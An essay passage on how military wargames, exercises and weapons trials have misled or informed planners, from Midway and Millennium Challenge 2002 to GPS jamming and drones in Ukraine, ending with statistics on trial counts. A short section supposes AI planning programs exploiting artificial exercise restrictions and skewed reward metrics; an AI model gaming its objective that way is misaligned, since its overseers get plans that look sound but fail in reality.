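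The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) examines the game's most famous moment, when the officer playing the Americans sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink the Akagi and the Kaga. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which saved the Akagi. The Kaga was still counted as sunk, but it reappeared in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. A month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships and two other carriers in the actual battle.

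Ugaki's ruling was reasonable, although it is usually taken as a sign that arrogance blinded him to a warning. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway found the carriers and dropped dozens of bombs without hitting a ship, and carrier-based dive-bombers did the fatal damage. The dice therefore came close to the real losses by overstating the accuracy of high-level bombers, and even Ugaki's three hits were too many.

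The evidence for the story is also thin. No records of the game survive, and the only witness to describe the dice was Mitsuo Fuchida, who commanded the Akagi's air group and published his account in 1951. Historians have found several errors in his account. For example, he wrote that a Japanese strike was minutes from take-off when the dive-bombers arrived, but official records show the aircraft were still in their hangars.

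The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* gives a different version, in which the player commanding the Americans did what Admiral Nimitz later did, with very similar results, and the umpire called it impossible. This could be a separate incident or a retelling of the same one. The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully call the whole event "four days of scripted silliness".

The Japanese took some precaution against American carriers. Vice Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carrier force, had instructions to keep half his strike aircraft armed to attack ships. On the morning of the battle, he ordered crews to rearm them for a second attack on Midway, then learned that American ships were nearby.

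A more serious flaw was the assumption that the Americans would be surprised. American codebreakers had identified Midway as the target and predicted an attack on 4 June, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*. Nimitz reinforced the island and stationed his carriers to the north-east. A different ruling on the bombers would not have revealed this danger. To reveal it, the organisers would have had to let the American player read the Japanese plan, and so admit that Japan's codes might not be secure.

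### Ninety days to the Sea of Azov

Before Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, Ukrainian, American and British officers played eight major tabletop wargames to build the campaign plan. In the best case simulated, the attackers needed 60 to 90 days to get to the Sea of Azov, which would isolate Russia's troops in the south. These figures come from a Washington Post investigation, part of which New Kontinent published as *Miscalculations, divisions marked offensive planning by U.S., Ukraine*.

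*Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, describes the original concept. Twelve armoured and mechanised brigades would break through on a 30-kilometre front, isolate the town of Tokmak within seven days, and then push south towards Melitopol. They were to move fast enough to face only six Russian regiments before reinforcements arrived.

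The 47th Brigade attacked on 7 June with orders to advance nearly nine miles in 24 hours and reach the village of Robotyne. It claimed the village on 28 August, 82 days later. The Washington Post's *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls* reports that the Ukrainians had advanced about 12 miles after almost six months.

The published accounts do not give the games' rules, so it is unclear which rules produced the timetable. The accounts identify some of the planners' doubtful assumptions. American officers thought that a mechanised frontal attack was feasible with the troops and weapons Ukraine had, despite very little air support. About 70 percent of the 47th Brigade's soldiers had never been in combat. A captured Russian map of one area, roughly four miles by four, listed more than 20,000 mines, or over 1,200 per square mile. The brigade's commander admitted underestimating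 the mines. Attack drones, which the next section covers, made movement even more dangerous.

According to RUSI, Ukraine's most serious planning error was to assume that the shock of the attack would make Russian troops break, as they had around Kharkiv in 2022. The troops held, and Russia could fight with all 105,000 soldiers it had in the sector.

The offensive was not a fair test of the games, because Ukraine never carried out the original concept, which RUSI calls sound. Western equipment arrived late, the brigades had too little training, and Ukraine split its effort in three directions. The Pentagon had wanted to start in mid-April, before Russia could strengthen its lines further. But a plan that needs twelve well-prepared brigades is of little use to an army that cannot get them ready in time. A good wargame should test whether the force will be available as well as what it could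 do.

The forecast was also only a best case, so one slow campaign cannot disprove it. American intelligence agencies gave the offensive a 50–50 chance of success, which is also consistent with failure. Judging the games fairly would require the full range of their results. If most runs ended in stalemate and the planners quoted one of the few that reached the sea, the planners were at fault rather than the games.

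### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 shows in unusual detail how controllers can overrule an exercise's result, but no war has tested its scenario, so it cannot show whether a forecast was right. The US Joint Forces Command spent $250 million on the exercise, which was set in 2007 and involved 13,500 service members. According to *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015), the exercise tested concepts including rapid decisive operations and effects-based operations, an idea that General Mattis shelved six years after the exercise.

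Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red side, which represented a country like Iran or Iraq. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko 2015) describes his opening attack. After receiving an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender, Van Riper struck first. He launched missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. The attack sank 19 simulated ships, including the carrier, in five or ten minutes.

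Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), became public in 2024 with some passages removed. It records that controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. They chose that figure to leave Blue, the American side, with just enough ships to continue.

Some errors in the simulation favoured Red. One prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. A naval expert rescored the battle without any hits by air-launched missiles, but this saved only one ship, a cruiser. Other errors helped Blue, which fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than the Navy would have had even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

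There was a good practical reason to restart, because real paratroopers and marines were waiting to take part in a landing and were available for only 36 hours. General Buck Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, said he had little choice and told the controllers to refloat the fleet. Giving the losing side another try makes sense for training, and Blue did learn from the defeat and beat off later attacks.

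The later restrictions on Red are much harder to justify as part of a test. Controllers forbade Red to fire on Blue's transport aircraft, ordered it to place air defences in the open, and refused its requests to use chemical weapons. Under one version of the night rules, only Blue's ground forces could start a fight. When Blue could not gather enough strength to attack four islands, the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. When Blue failed to find the Red commander, they scripted his location each day until a raid killed him. By then Van Riper had stepped down as commander, six days into the exercise, because the controllers were giving orders directly to his chief of staff.

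Kernan told Van Riper that the real enemy would never have behaved as Van Riper did, and later said that the exercise had not been about winning. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, insisted that it "was not rigged". Officials announced that the exercise had validated all 11 major concepts. Zenko argues that popular accounts rely too heavily on Van Riper, who distrusted the concepts from the start, and that Congress's requirements made some of the problems inevitable. But Joint Forces Command conceded in its own 752-page report that the controllers limited Red's freedom until "the end state was scripted". Participants could still learn a great deal from an exercise run that way, but it could not validate the concepts.

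The controllers also misjudged how Red would communicate. Because Blue could intercept radio and telephone calls, Van Riper sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had airfield towers signal aircraft with lights. The controllers' staff assumed that once Blue bombed Red's communications network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could tap. They dropped this assumption only after detailed briefings.

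Millennium Challenge foreshadowed the 2003 invasion of Iraq only in the broad sense that a weaker enemy can use simple methods well. Iraq did not ambush an American fleet, and the exercise did not predict the long insurgency that followed the invasion. Some writers still treat it as a prophecy, and the National Security Archive (2024) quotes a claim that its findings foreshadowed the challenges of the invasion.

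### The Western Approaches Tactical Unit

The Royal Navy ran a far more successful programme in Liverpool, where it set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit in January 1942 to find better ways of protecting Atlantic convoys from German submarines. Captain Gilbert Roberts led the unit, and most of its staff were members of the Women's Royal Naval Service.

The unit played its games on a large floor marked out as a stretch of ocean, where staff moved the ships in short turns. Officers playing escort captains saw the floor only through narrow openings in a screen, and they could not make out the chalk that staff used to track the submarine. They had to decide what to do with about as much information as a real captain would have at night.

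One of the first problems Roberts and his staff studied was how submarines attacked after dark. Escorts usually searched outside the convoy, where they expected the submarine to be. By replaying recent attacks, the staff worked out that submarines were hiding inside the convoy, where they could fire at close range, then dive and let the convoy pass overhead. They designed a new drill, Raspberry, that brought the escorts back to search around and behind the convoy.

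The unit began with retrodiction, using past sinkings to work out what the enemy had done, but escorts could then try the drill in the next battle and their captains reported back. Around 5,000 officers took the unit's course during the war, many of them fresh from convoys, so the unit regularly got new evidence for its games. When German submarines began using torpedoes that homed in on propeller noise in 1943, the unit produced a counter-drill.

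It is difficult to say how many ships the unit saved, because better radar, long-range aircraft, codebreaking and additional escorts arrived during the same period, and nobody compared escorts that used the new drills with similar ones that did not. Convoy battles were also fairly easy to model. The unit knew the ships' speeds and turning circles and roughly how far sonar could reach. Each battle involved a few dozen vessels, and another usually followed soon. Planners of a single great offensive have none of these advantages.

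### American naval games between the world wars

Between the world wars, the US Naval War College played more than 300 wargames, many against an opponent that represented Japan. The fleet also held 21 large exercises at sea, called Fleet Problems, between 1923 and 1940. Officers moved between the college and the fleet, so the fleet could test ideas from the wargames with real ships.

Early American plans for a war with Japan called for the fleet to cross the Pacific quickly to the Philippines and fight a decisive battle there. In repeated wargames, the fleet arrived short of fuel and ships, far from any dockyard. These results helped persuade planners to expect a slower advance that captured bases along the way, which is roughly how the United States fought the war.

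The games also influenced the use of aircraft carriers by suggesting that a carrier's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could launch at once. Joseph Reeves, who had studied and taught at the college, took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925. He made the crew of the fleet's only carrier work much faster, which let the ship operate about three times as many aircraft. In the 1929 Fleet Problem, he took the carrier Saratoga on a surprise raid against the Panama Canal. The raid succeeded, but opposing forces then caught the Saratoga and umpires ruled it sunk. Carriers in the coming war proved both powerful and easy to sink, as the exercise had indicated.

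Nimitz overstated the games' value when he later wrote that they had left nothing in the Pacific war to surprise him except the kamikaze attacks near its end. The Allies lost four heavy cruisers off Savo Island on one night in August 1942 because Japan was skilled at night fighting and had a torpedo with several times the range Americans expected. A 1932 exercise had included a carrier raid on Pearl Harbor at dawn on a Sunday, yet the base was unprepared when Japan attacked in the same way nine years later.

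Umpire rules misled the submarine force much as they had the tank destroyers. In peacetime exercises, umpires were quick to rule a submarine lost once an aircraft or a sonar operator had detected it. Captains learned to stay deep and aim by sound, which rarely worked in war. The Navy replaced about 30 percent of its submarine captains in 1942, largely because they were too cautious or sank too few ships.

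No game could have revealed the faults in the submarines' main torpedo, which ran too deep and had exploders that often failed. The Navy had almost never tested it with live warheads, partly because each torpedo was expensive. A few dozen live shots in the 1930s would probably have exposed most of the faults. Engineers corrected the last major one in autumn 1943, nearly two years after the United States entered the war.

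### What an AI designer would inherit

An AI designer would inherit a simulation's physics errors and probably make them worse. The officers of 1941 benefited from the rule that protected anti-tank guns, but they still built armies with a conventional mix of forces. Rewarding a program for the number of tanks ruled out of action would have favored a force full of guns, without the infantry that protects them.

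AI would also make such a rule much easier to question. Nobody could repeat the Carolinas manoeuvres with vulnerable guns, but a simulation can run both versions overnight. The manual gave both the simplification and the reason for it, so a language model asked to list doubtful assumptions might well have included it. Running more versions would not reveal faults that nobody has measured, such as those in the American torpedo.

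An AI playing Red could expose some errors about the opponent but miss others. It would not be constrained by a senior officer's rank, and it could try far more attacks than one retired general. It might well have found Van Riper's missile strike, since the simulation already contained the missiles, boats and aircraft. It would have been much less likely to find his use of couriers and signal lamps if the software offered only radio and telephones. The missing possibility at Midway was that the enemy had read the plan, and in Ukraine it was that Russian soldiers would hold. A simulation can represent both possibilities, but someone has to include them and choose how likely they are.

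Institutional pressure could still distort the results when an AI program does the planning. The program has no career to protect, but people would still choose the starting positions, decide what counts as success and order restarts. The participants in Millennium Challenge knew that the ban on shooting at transport aircraft was artificial. A planning program trained under the same ban would learn to rely on the enemy never shooting at these aircraft, and would send as much of its force as possible by air.

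Human opponents can also protest. Van Riper resigned his command and e-mailed colleagues, and the story reached the newspapers. A simulated opponent would follow the restrictions, and an outsider might have to read configuration files to discover them. Software can, however, record every change automatically. If an armed force kept both the original result and the revised one, a reviewer could see exactly what the controllers had changed, whereas historians of the Midway games have only Fuchida's account.

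The Liverpool unit's staff worked on one recurring problem, used measured quantities and received reports from people who had just faced the enemy. This suggests that a good arrangement would need the same three things. An AI could speed up the games played between reports, but new reports would still come only after new convoy battles.

### A selected record

These cases cannot show how often exercises mislead, because they are famous for the dramatic events that followed, and most wargames are not followed by such events. Suppose that 1,000 wargames precede real operations and 900 give sound advice. If historians write about half of the 100 failures but only one in fifty of the successes, the published record will contain 50 failures and 18 successes. A reader would conclude that about three in four wargames fail, when only one in ten does.

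Some successes also leave no trace, such as when a game persuades a commander to drop a bad plan. Games held before the Gulf War may have done this. Secrecy hides other cases, probably failures more often than successes, because armed forces have less reason to publicise their failures.

Successes can mislead too. Nimitz was praising the college where he had studied. With more than 300 games, some were bound to resemble later events, and a fair count would include all the predicted events that never happened. The 1932 mock attack on Pearl Harbor looks prophetic largely because Japan later made the same attack.

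To measure a real failure rate, organisations would have to record their predictions before a war and check all of them afterwards, including the unremarkable ones. RAND has done something similar. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) reports on discussions among researchers who had spent eight years designing and running games about Russia. They met in mid-2022 to examine the opening months of the invasion. The comparison is indirect because most of their games were about defending the Baltic states, not Ukraine.

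## How weapons and tactics fared against enemies who adapted

A weapon can work well when it enters a war and poorly six months later, because the enemy has had time to study it. The best recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where both sides have changed their equipment constantly since 2022 and journalists have obtained some of the confidential results. Some weapons that passed their tests also struggled there for reasons that had little to do with the Russians.

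### Excalibur under jamming

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates the crew enters before firing. Sensors in the shell estimate its position from its movements, and GPS signals correct the errors that build up in flight. An enemy can jam those signals by drowning them out with noise, or spoof them by sending false ones.

The US Army tested the Ib version of the shell at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in early 2014. *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), found the shell accurate enough with or without GPS jamming. The median miss was 2 metres against a requirement of 10, and estimated reliability was 97 percent.

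Ukrainian researchers later studied nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired around Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut between December 2022 and August 2023. The share of confirmed hits peaked at 55 percent, then fell to 7 percent in July and 6 percent in August, according to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*. The figures come from confidential Ukrainian reports. The New York Times (2024) saw one of them and heard a description of another. The Washington Post, which revealed the reports, says they blamed Russian jamming. Ukraine gave up the shell in 2023, and the United States stopped supplying it.

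The size of the fall is less certain than these percentages suggest. The researchers cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that nobody saw where many of them landed. If unobserved shells were counted as misses, the share understates the shell's accuracy. For example, if half the shells still hit but observers saw only one impact in five, the confirmed rate would be 10 percent.

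Kyiv Post notes that the press accounts do not define a hit, and lists other possible causes, such as errors in the target's height or crews skipping the slow calculations the shell requires. It also gives the reported cost per hit, which rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. If a shell cost about $100,000, those figures would mean that one in three hit at first and one in 19 at the worst point. At a hit rate of 55 percent, the initial cost per hit would have been about $180,000. The shell may therefore have been less accurate at first than the 55 percent figure implies, or the cost and the hit rate may cover different sets of shells.

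Accounts also differ on how fast the decline was. In *Too Critical to Fail*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Patt (2024) described a fall from 70 percent to 6 percent in six weeks and credited his examples to Jack Watling of RUSI. In the Ukrainian study, a similar fall took seven months. Both could be true if Russian jammers reached one part of the front much earlier than others, but anyone who uses Excalibur to estimate how fast an enemy adapts should treat six weeks as the fast end of a wide range.

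Jamming is still the most likely main cause, because other GPS-guided weapons also performed worse that year. The Yuma test was not necessarily wrong, because Ukraine may have fired an older version of the shell. The Army had released the earliest version to its troops before thoroughly evaluating it under GPS jamming. Even a fair test against jammers in 2014 could measure the shell only against the jamming that American testers set up, while the Russian operators in 2023 had months of real attacks to learn from.

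### Repairs that lasted a few weeks

The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one, went through more of the cycle of adaptation. It surprised the Russians when it arrived in February 2023, but within weeks bombs were missing by 65 feet to three-quarters of a mile. The manufacturer delivered a more resistant guidance system in May. Russian forces added countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. Even so, the rate stayed above 60 percent for much of the year, so the upgrade was worthwhile.

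Jamming alone does not easily explain the largest misses. According to the US Air Force, a JDAM that loses GPS should still land within about 30 metres of its target half the time, if the aircraft gives it an accurate starting position. Kyiv Post notes that Ukraine's Soviet-built jets may not have been able to pass on the encrypted GPS data that Western aircraft supply. The bombs may also have followed false GPS signals, which can cause larger misses than having no signal.

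Some weapons held up much better. Nearly 90 percent of the small GBU-39 bombs that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets, according to the Ukrainian assessments. A ground-launched version of the same bomb proved ineffective, although it presumably faced similar jamming. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, described a weapon that had failed because of jamming and tactical and logistical problems. He said soldiers in a desperate fight will "try it three times and then they just throw it aside". Other experts took him to mean the ground-launched bomb.

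The GBU-39's record was also short, because Ukraine received the bomb in November 2023 and finished its assessments by April 2024. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to become ineffective within a year. To counter the jamming, Ukraine asked for old unguided cluster rockets, which cover an area and need no satellite signal, and sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing guided rockets. A senior American official told The Washington Post, without giving examples, that the Pentagon had foreseen some of the jamming and that it and manufacturers sometimes supplied solutions within hours or days.

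### Drones that passed their tests

Helsing, the German company behind the Centaur air-combat agent, also makes the HX-2, a 12-kilogram attack drone. Its software picks out possible targets in the camera image, and once the pilot confirms one, the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. Helsing reports hit rates at or near 100 percent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. According to a leaked account described by UNITED24 Media, all 17 launches hit in a trial at the Munster training area in Germany.

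The early results in Ukraine were far worse. Militarnyi's *WELT* summarises a German newspaper's report of a Ukrainian document in which the HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 cases. Both samples are small, but luck is a poor explanation for the difference. Using 95 percent confidence intervals, 17 out of 17 is consistent with a true rate of about 80 percent or higher, and 5 out of 14 with a rate of about 65 percent or lower.

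According to the document, the main causes were unstable video, a limited ability to acquire targets, and touch controls that forced pilots into risky manoeuvres, rather than Russian air defences. Bloomberg had earlier reported that mechanical trouble with the catapult kept three quarters of the drones from launching in one set of front-line tests. European Pravda's *Media* (2026), which relays the Bloomberg investigation, adds that the drone lacked some of the AI components meant for autonomous flight, and that Ukraine had paused further orders.

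Helsing called this account misleading. It said the unit that tested the drone had asked for more than 1,000 others, Ukraine had approved the drone for front-line use, and Helsing was delivering several hundred a month. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) gives a rare independent view. When its reporter joined a crew near Pokrovsk, the motor would not start at first because the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. The drone took off on a later try, but the sky clouded over, navigation became difficult and the crew aborted the flight. On its next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a proper assessment, and did not give a hit rate.

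By October 2026 the HX-2 was performing better, at least according to people in the industry. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a source who said that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions and that some units valued the drone for reaching targets others could not. Helsing reported a 100 percent strike rate in a three-week European trial in Portugal that autumn, with satellite navigation completely jammed. The trial covered one of the conditions that matter at the front, but it does not show how the drone would cope with a jammed video link or a week of bad weather.

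The American company Anduril had a similar experience earlier in the war, when it sent Ukraine about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare. According to a person with direct knowledge, the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation would disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone had trouble with jamming at first, and that it had applied the lessons in an updated model delivered in December 2023. The company also called later crashes in American tests isolated and an intentional part of development. That is a fair defence of testing, but it does not show that a drone is ready for war.

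Calling all of these problems "adaptation" can obscure the difference between enemy action and ordinary friction. The enemy improves its jamming from month to month, but a catapult can stick without any enemy, and a longer trial with tired soldiers and wet equipment could reveal that fault. Governments still buy weapons largely based on trials. In November 2026, two German attack drones passed live-fire tests that cleared the way for deliveries before the end of the year, according to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026).

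### The drone and countermeasure cycle

An ordinary attack drone receives its pilot's commands by radio. Ignoring hills and differences between antennas, the strength of a jammer's signal at the drone, compared with the pilot's, is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2$$

where $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the power that the jammer and the pilot transmit on the drone's channel, and $d_J$ and $d_S$ are their distances from the drone. If the pilot is 10 kilometres away, the jammer is 500 metres away and both transmit with equal power, the jamming is 400 times as strong. The drone is therefore most likely to lose its commands near the target, if the target carries a jammer. Changing frequency helps because the jammer then has to find the new channel or spread its power. Spread over 20 channels, the same jammer is only 20 times as strong as the pilot on each.

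*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, uses interviews and open sources to date the main steps in the contest between drones and jammers in Ukraine. In spring 2022, commercial camera drones let Ukrainians spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers, and by autumn Ukrainian crews had added amplifiers, remote antennas and extra batteries. Small strike drones steered through a camera arrived in early 2023. During that year, jammers shrank from several tonnes to between 1 and 30 kilograms, light enough for a soldier to carry, and operators learned to identify and jam the frequencies that drones used.

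Fibre-optic drones avoided the problem by replacing the radio link with a thin cable that unwinds behind the drone and carries the commands and video, leaving no signal to jam or detect. The cable adds weight, reduces speed and makes the drone harder to handle. Ukrainians had experimented with the idea since 2022, but Russia was the first to produce such drones on a large scale, from November 2024. Defenders then had to rely mostly on physical means such as nets, guns and other drones.

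Onboard guidance is another way to overcome jamming. If software can hold the target in the camera image for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is worst, the drone no longer needs the pilot there. Kostiuk and colleagues report that even modest algorithms raised hit rates in 2024, though they give no figure. Drones with software that finds targets by itself followed in 2025.

| Innovation | In use on a large scale | Enemy's response | Approximate delay |
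|---|---|---|---|
| Camera drones | Spring 2022 | Truck-mounted jammers, then longer-range drones by autumn | A few months for each side |
| Camera-steered strike drones | Early 2023 | Small jammers, during 2023 | Several months |
| Russian fibre-optic drones | November 2024 | Ukrainian versions, by mid-2025 | Seven or eight months |

Other estimates are much shorter. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025), from an Australian policy institute, reports that new battlefield technologies stayed in service for about seven months in 2022, three to four months in 2024 and four to six weeks by early 2025. Patt testified that a radio needs reprogramming or replacement after three months and that a new weapon has two weeks of peak effectiveness. Neither source publishes the cases behind its averages, and a weapon can pass its peak long before anyone replaces it.

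The estimates are easier to reconcile if small changes happen faster than large ones. A team can load new frequencies within days, but a new way of controlling drones needs factories and trained pilots. Fibre-optic control took roughly two years to go from Ukrainian experiments to Russian mass production. When Ukraine copied it, officials approved more than 80 designs within months, according to the Atlantic Council. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told The Strategist that the real competition was in producing more, not in inventing. Paperwork also adds delay. One Ukrainian organisation waited nine months to have a mobile repair workshop certified, even though it had written the criteria itself.

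Analysts disagree about whether Russia or Ukraine leads in drone innovation. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* reports front-line commanders' view that Russia probably has a slight lead, while the Atlantic Council thinks Ukraine now leads in some aspects of fibre-optic drones. Whichever side leads, a concept optimised in 2023 would have relied on portable jammers as the main defence against small drones. By early 2025, a force using that concept could have sent vehicles forward behind jammers that had no effect on many of the drones attacking them.

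### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

An enemy can use countermeasures to stop a weapon from reaching its target, or decoys to lead the attacker to choose the wrong one. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days to end their campaign in Kosovo, and most of its aircraft flew high to avoid missiles. Serbian troops hid their vehicles and built dummies, including guns made from logs on old truck wheels and a fake bridge of plastic sheeting near a real one.

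The Pentagon's claims at the end of the war were several times higher than what investigators later found on the ground. Newsweek published the investigators' figures in 2000, after NATO had released its own revised estimate.

| Target | Claimed, June 1999 | NATO's estimate, September 1999 | Wrecks the Air Force team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
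| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

The counts in the last column are probably too low, because the Serbs could tow away damaged vehicles before the team arrived, and NATO's estimate also used photographs and pilots' reports. But even if Serbian troops had removed two wrecks for every one they left, the number of destroyed tanks would be 42, about a third of the first claim. Yugoslavia still gave in, so the campaign achieved its political aim, although it had much less effect on the army in the field than the claims suggested.

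A short calculation shows why dummies do so much damage. Let $r$ be the number of real vehicles, $d$ the number of dummies, $t$ the chance that a sensor reports a real vehicle and $f$ the chance that it reports a dummy as real. The share of reported targets that are real is

$$\frac{r\,t}{r\,t + d\,f}$$

On a test range with 100 vehicles and no dummies, a sensor with $t = 0.9$ reports 90 targets, all real. With 300 dummies that deceive it 70 percent of the time, the same sensor reports 300 targets, of which 30 percent are real. A force that fired 90 missiles expecting 90 hits would destroy about 27 vehicles, even if every missile flew perfectly.

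An automated search is particularly vulnerable to decoys because it learns which heat, shape or movement distinguished targets in its data, and the enemy needs to copy only those features. If a simulator records each burning object as a destroyed tank, it will also score attacks on dummies as successes. DW's HX-2 crew said that the drone could not detect whether a target had already been destroyed, so a wreck might serve as a free decoy.

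Russia now uses decoys mainly to exhaust air defences. On 7 September 2025 it launched 805 attack drones and decoys at Ukraine in one operation, its largest up to then. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) describes decoys made of cheap materials that force Ukraine to use expensive defences against them. Suppose 400 attack drones and 400 decoys arrive, and the defender has 500 interceptors that never miss but no way to tell decoys from attack drones. It would stop 250 attack drones on average, and 150 would get through. With perfect identification, it would stop all 400 and have 100 interceptors left. Ukraine has responded partly with cheap interceptor drones, so it loses less money when it shoots down a decoy.

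The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine has revived chaff, clouds of tiny metal-coated fibres that confuse radar, to help its long-range drones get through Russian defences. Air forces have used chaff since the Second World War, so a modeller could easily include it, but would still have to guess when the enemy would use it and how much.

### Hedgehog 2025

The Hedgehog 2025 exercise, held in Estonia in May 2025, suggested that much of this experience had not reached the rest of NATO. It involved more than 16,000 troops from 12 countries, with Ukrainian drone specialists among the opposing force. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that a team of about ten Ukrainians had scored 17 simulated kills of armoured vehicles and 30 strikes on other targets in roughly half a day. Allied soldiers had moved about, parked vehicles and pitched tents with little attempt at concealment.

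The kills were simulated, so they depended on the exercise's rules for what a drone hit destroys, much as the results of duels between tanks and guns in 1941 depended on McNair's rules. Soldiers also take more risks when the drones overhead carry no explosives. But Ukrainians and Russians had for years been posting videos that showed how dangerous drones made moving in the open. The allied units had access to this information but lacked the habits Ukrainians had acquired under fire, such as scattering into groups of two or three and staying under cover.

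In the exercise, ten people with recent combat experience needed only hours to expose a weakness that a scripted opponent might never have used, which suggests that exercises can help find such problems. It also shows a risk for any concept that depends on troops behaving as its designer assumes. Even if an AI system knew everything published about drones in Ukraine, the units carrying out its plan might still park in the open.

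### Turning battlefield data into better models

War also produces evidence that peacetime modellers lack. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had gathered about two million hours of footage by late 2024, according to its founder. Ukraine also awards drone pilots points for kills. Pilots can spend the points on equipment, and the records help to train AI models. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, told The Strategist that both sides already used battlefield data in planning and wargaming. In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train AI models on its annotated combat images. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that Russia and China are also collecting such data.

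Several reports describe gains from front-line feedback. Patt told Congress that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones were about 50 percent effective, compared with barely 20 percent for units that relied on companies and longer supply chains. The comparison may overstate the benefit of reprogramming, because units with their own programmers probably have better pilots and commanders too. A sergeant told DW that Helsing's older HF-1 drone also did badly at first, but hit more than half its targets around Pokrovsk after the company acted on complaints. But according to a November 2025 German defence ministry presentation described by Kyiv Post, about 40 percent of the HF-1s delivered to Ukraine were still in storage.

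Experience from Ukraine can also carry over to other forces. InternetUA's *Досвід війни в Україні допоміг німецьким виробникам дронів обійти США* (2026) relays a German report on an exercise in Lithuania where the HX-2 outperformed some American systems under heavy jamming. One American reconnaissance drone could not work effectively, so the troops used the HX-2 to search for targets as well as attack them. The same article says that Washington had moved 10,000 interceptor drones tested in Ukraine to the Middle East, where American forces fought Iran in 2026. The move suggests that American planning had not provided enough cheap defences against drones, but this evidence is indirect and does not show what any simulation had predicted.

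All these gains were in particular weapons. None of the figures measures whether battlefield data improved a simulator, or whether the improved simulator ranked new operational concepts more accurately. Improving a drone's aim is also an easier problem, because each flight ends in a hit or a miss within minutes, and a crew may fly several in a day.

The footage can also mislead a model trained on it. When jamming cuts a drone's link, the video may stop just when the failure would be most informative, so the recordings can contain too many successes, as robot recordings often do. Pilots who earn more points for certain targets will look for them, which makes those targets seem more common than they are. Unless someone labels a burning dummy as a dummy, the model will learn to treat it as a real target.

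The age of the data is harder to correct. If collecting recordings, labelling them and retraining a simulator takes six months, and technologies last four to six weeks at the front, the enemy may go through four to six generations of equipment before anyone uses the result. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia tests improvised changes to its long-range attack drones in combat, then standardises the ones that work, in a cycle of weeks rather than years. Faster software can shorten the delay in retraining, but recordings of how an enemy fights today's tactics cannot show how it will respond to a new one, which is the Lucas critique again. Before November 2024, Ukraine's archive contained years of jamming but very little about how to stop a large force of drones that no longer used radio.

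## How much real-world testing is needed, and whether AI can speed it up

A concept that succeeds in simulation still has to work in the field. The number of field trials depends on what testers want to show, and some claims require far more trials than any army could run.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a concept succeeds with probability $p$ in every trial, and one trial doesn't affect the next, it succeeds $n$ times in a row with probability $p^n$. Suppose testers want 95 percent confidence that a concept is at least 90 percent reliable. They need a run of successes so long that a concept below that standard would achieve it less than 5 percent of the time:

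$$0.9^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} \approx 28.4$$

So 29 trials without a failure are enough. A concept that is exactly 90 percent reliable passes this test about 5 percent of the time, and even one that is 99 percent reliable passes only 75 percent of the time.

Choosing between two similar concepts takes many more trials. If they win at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with an average of $\bar p$, the number of trials needed for each concept is roughly

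$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference that isn't there to 5 percent. The 0.842 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, at 80 percent.

| What testers want to show | Real trials needed |
|---|---|
| At least 90% reliable, with no failures | 29 |
| At least 90% reliable, with one failure | 46 |
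| At least 99% reliable, with no failures | 299 |
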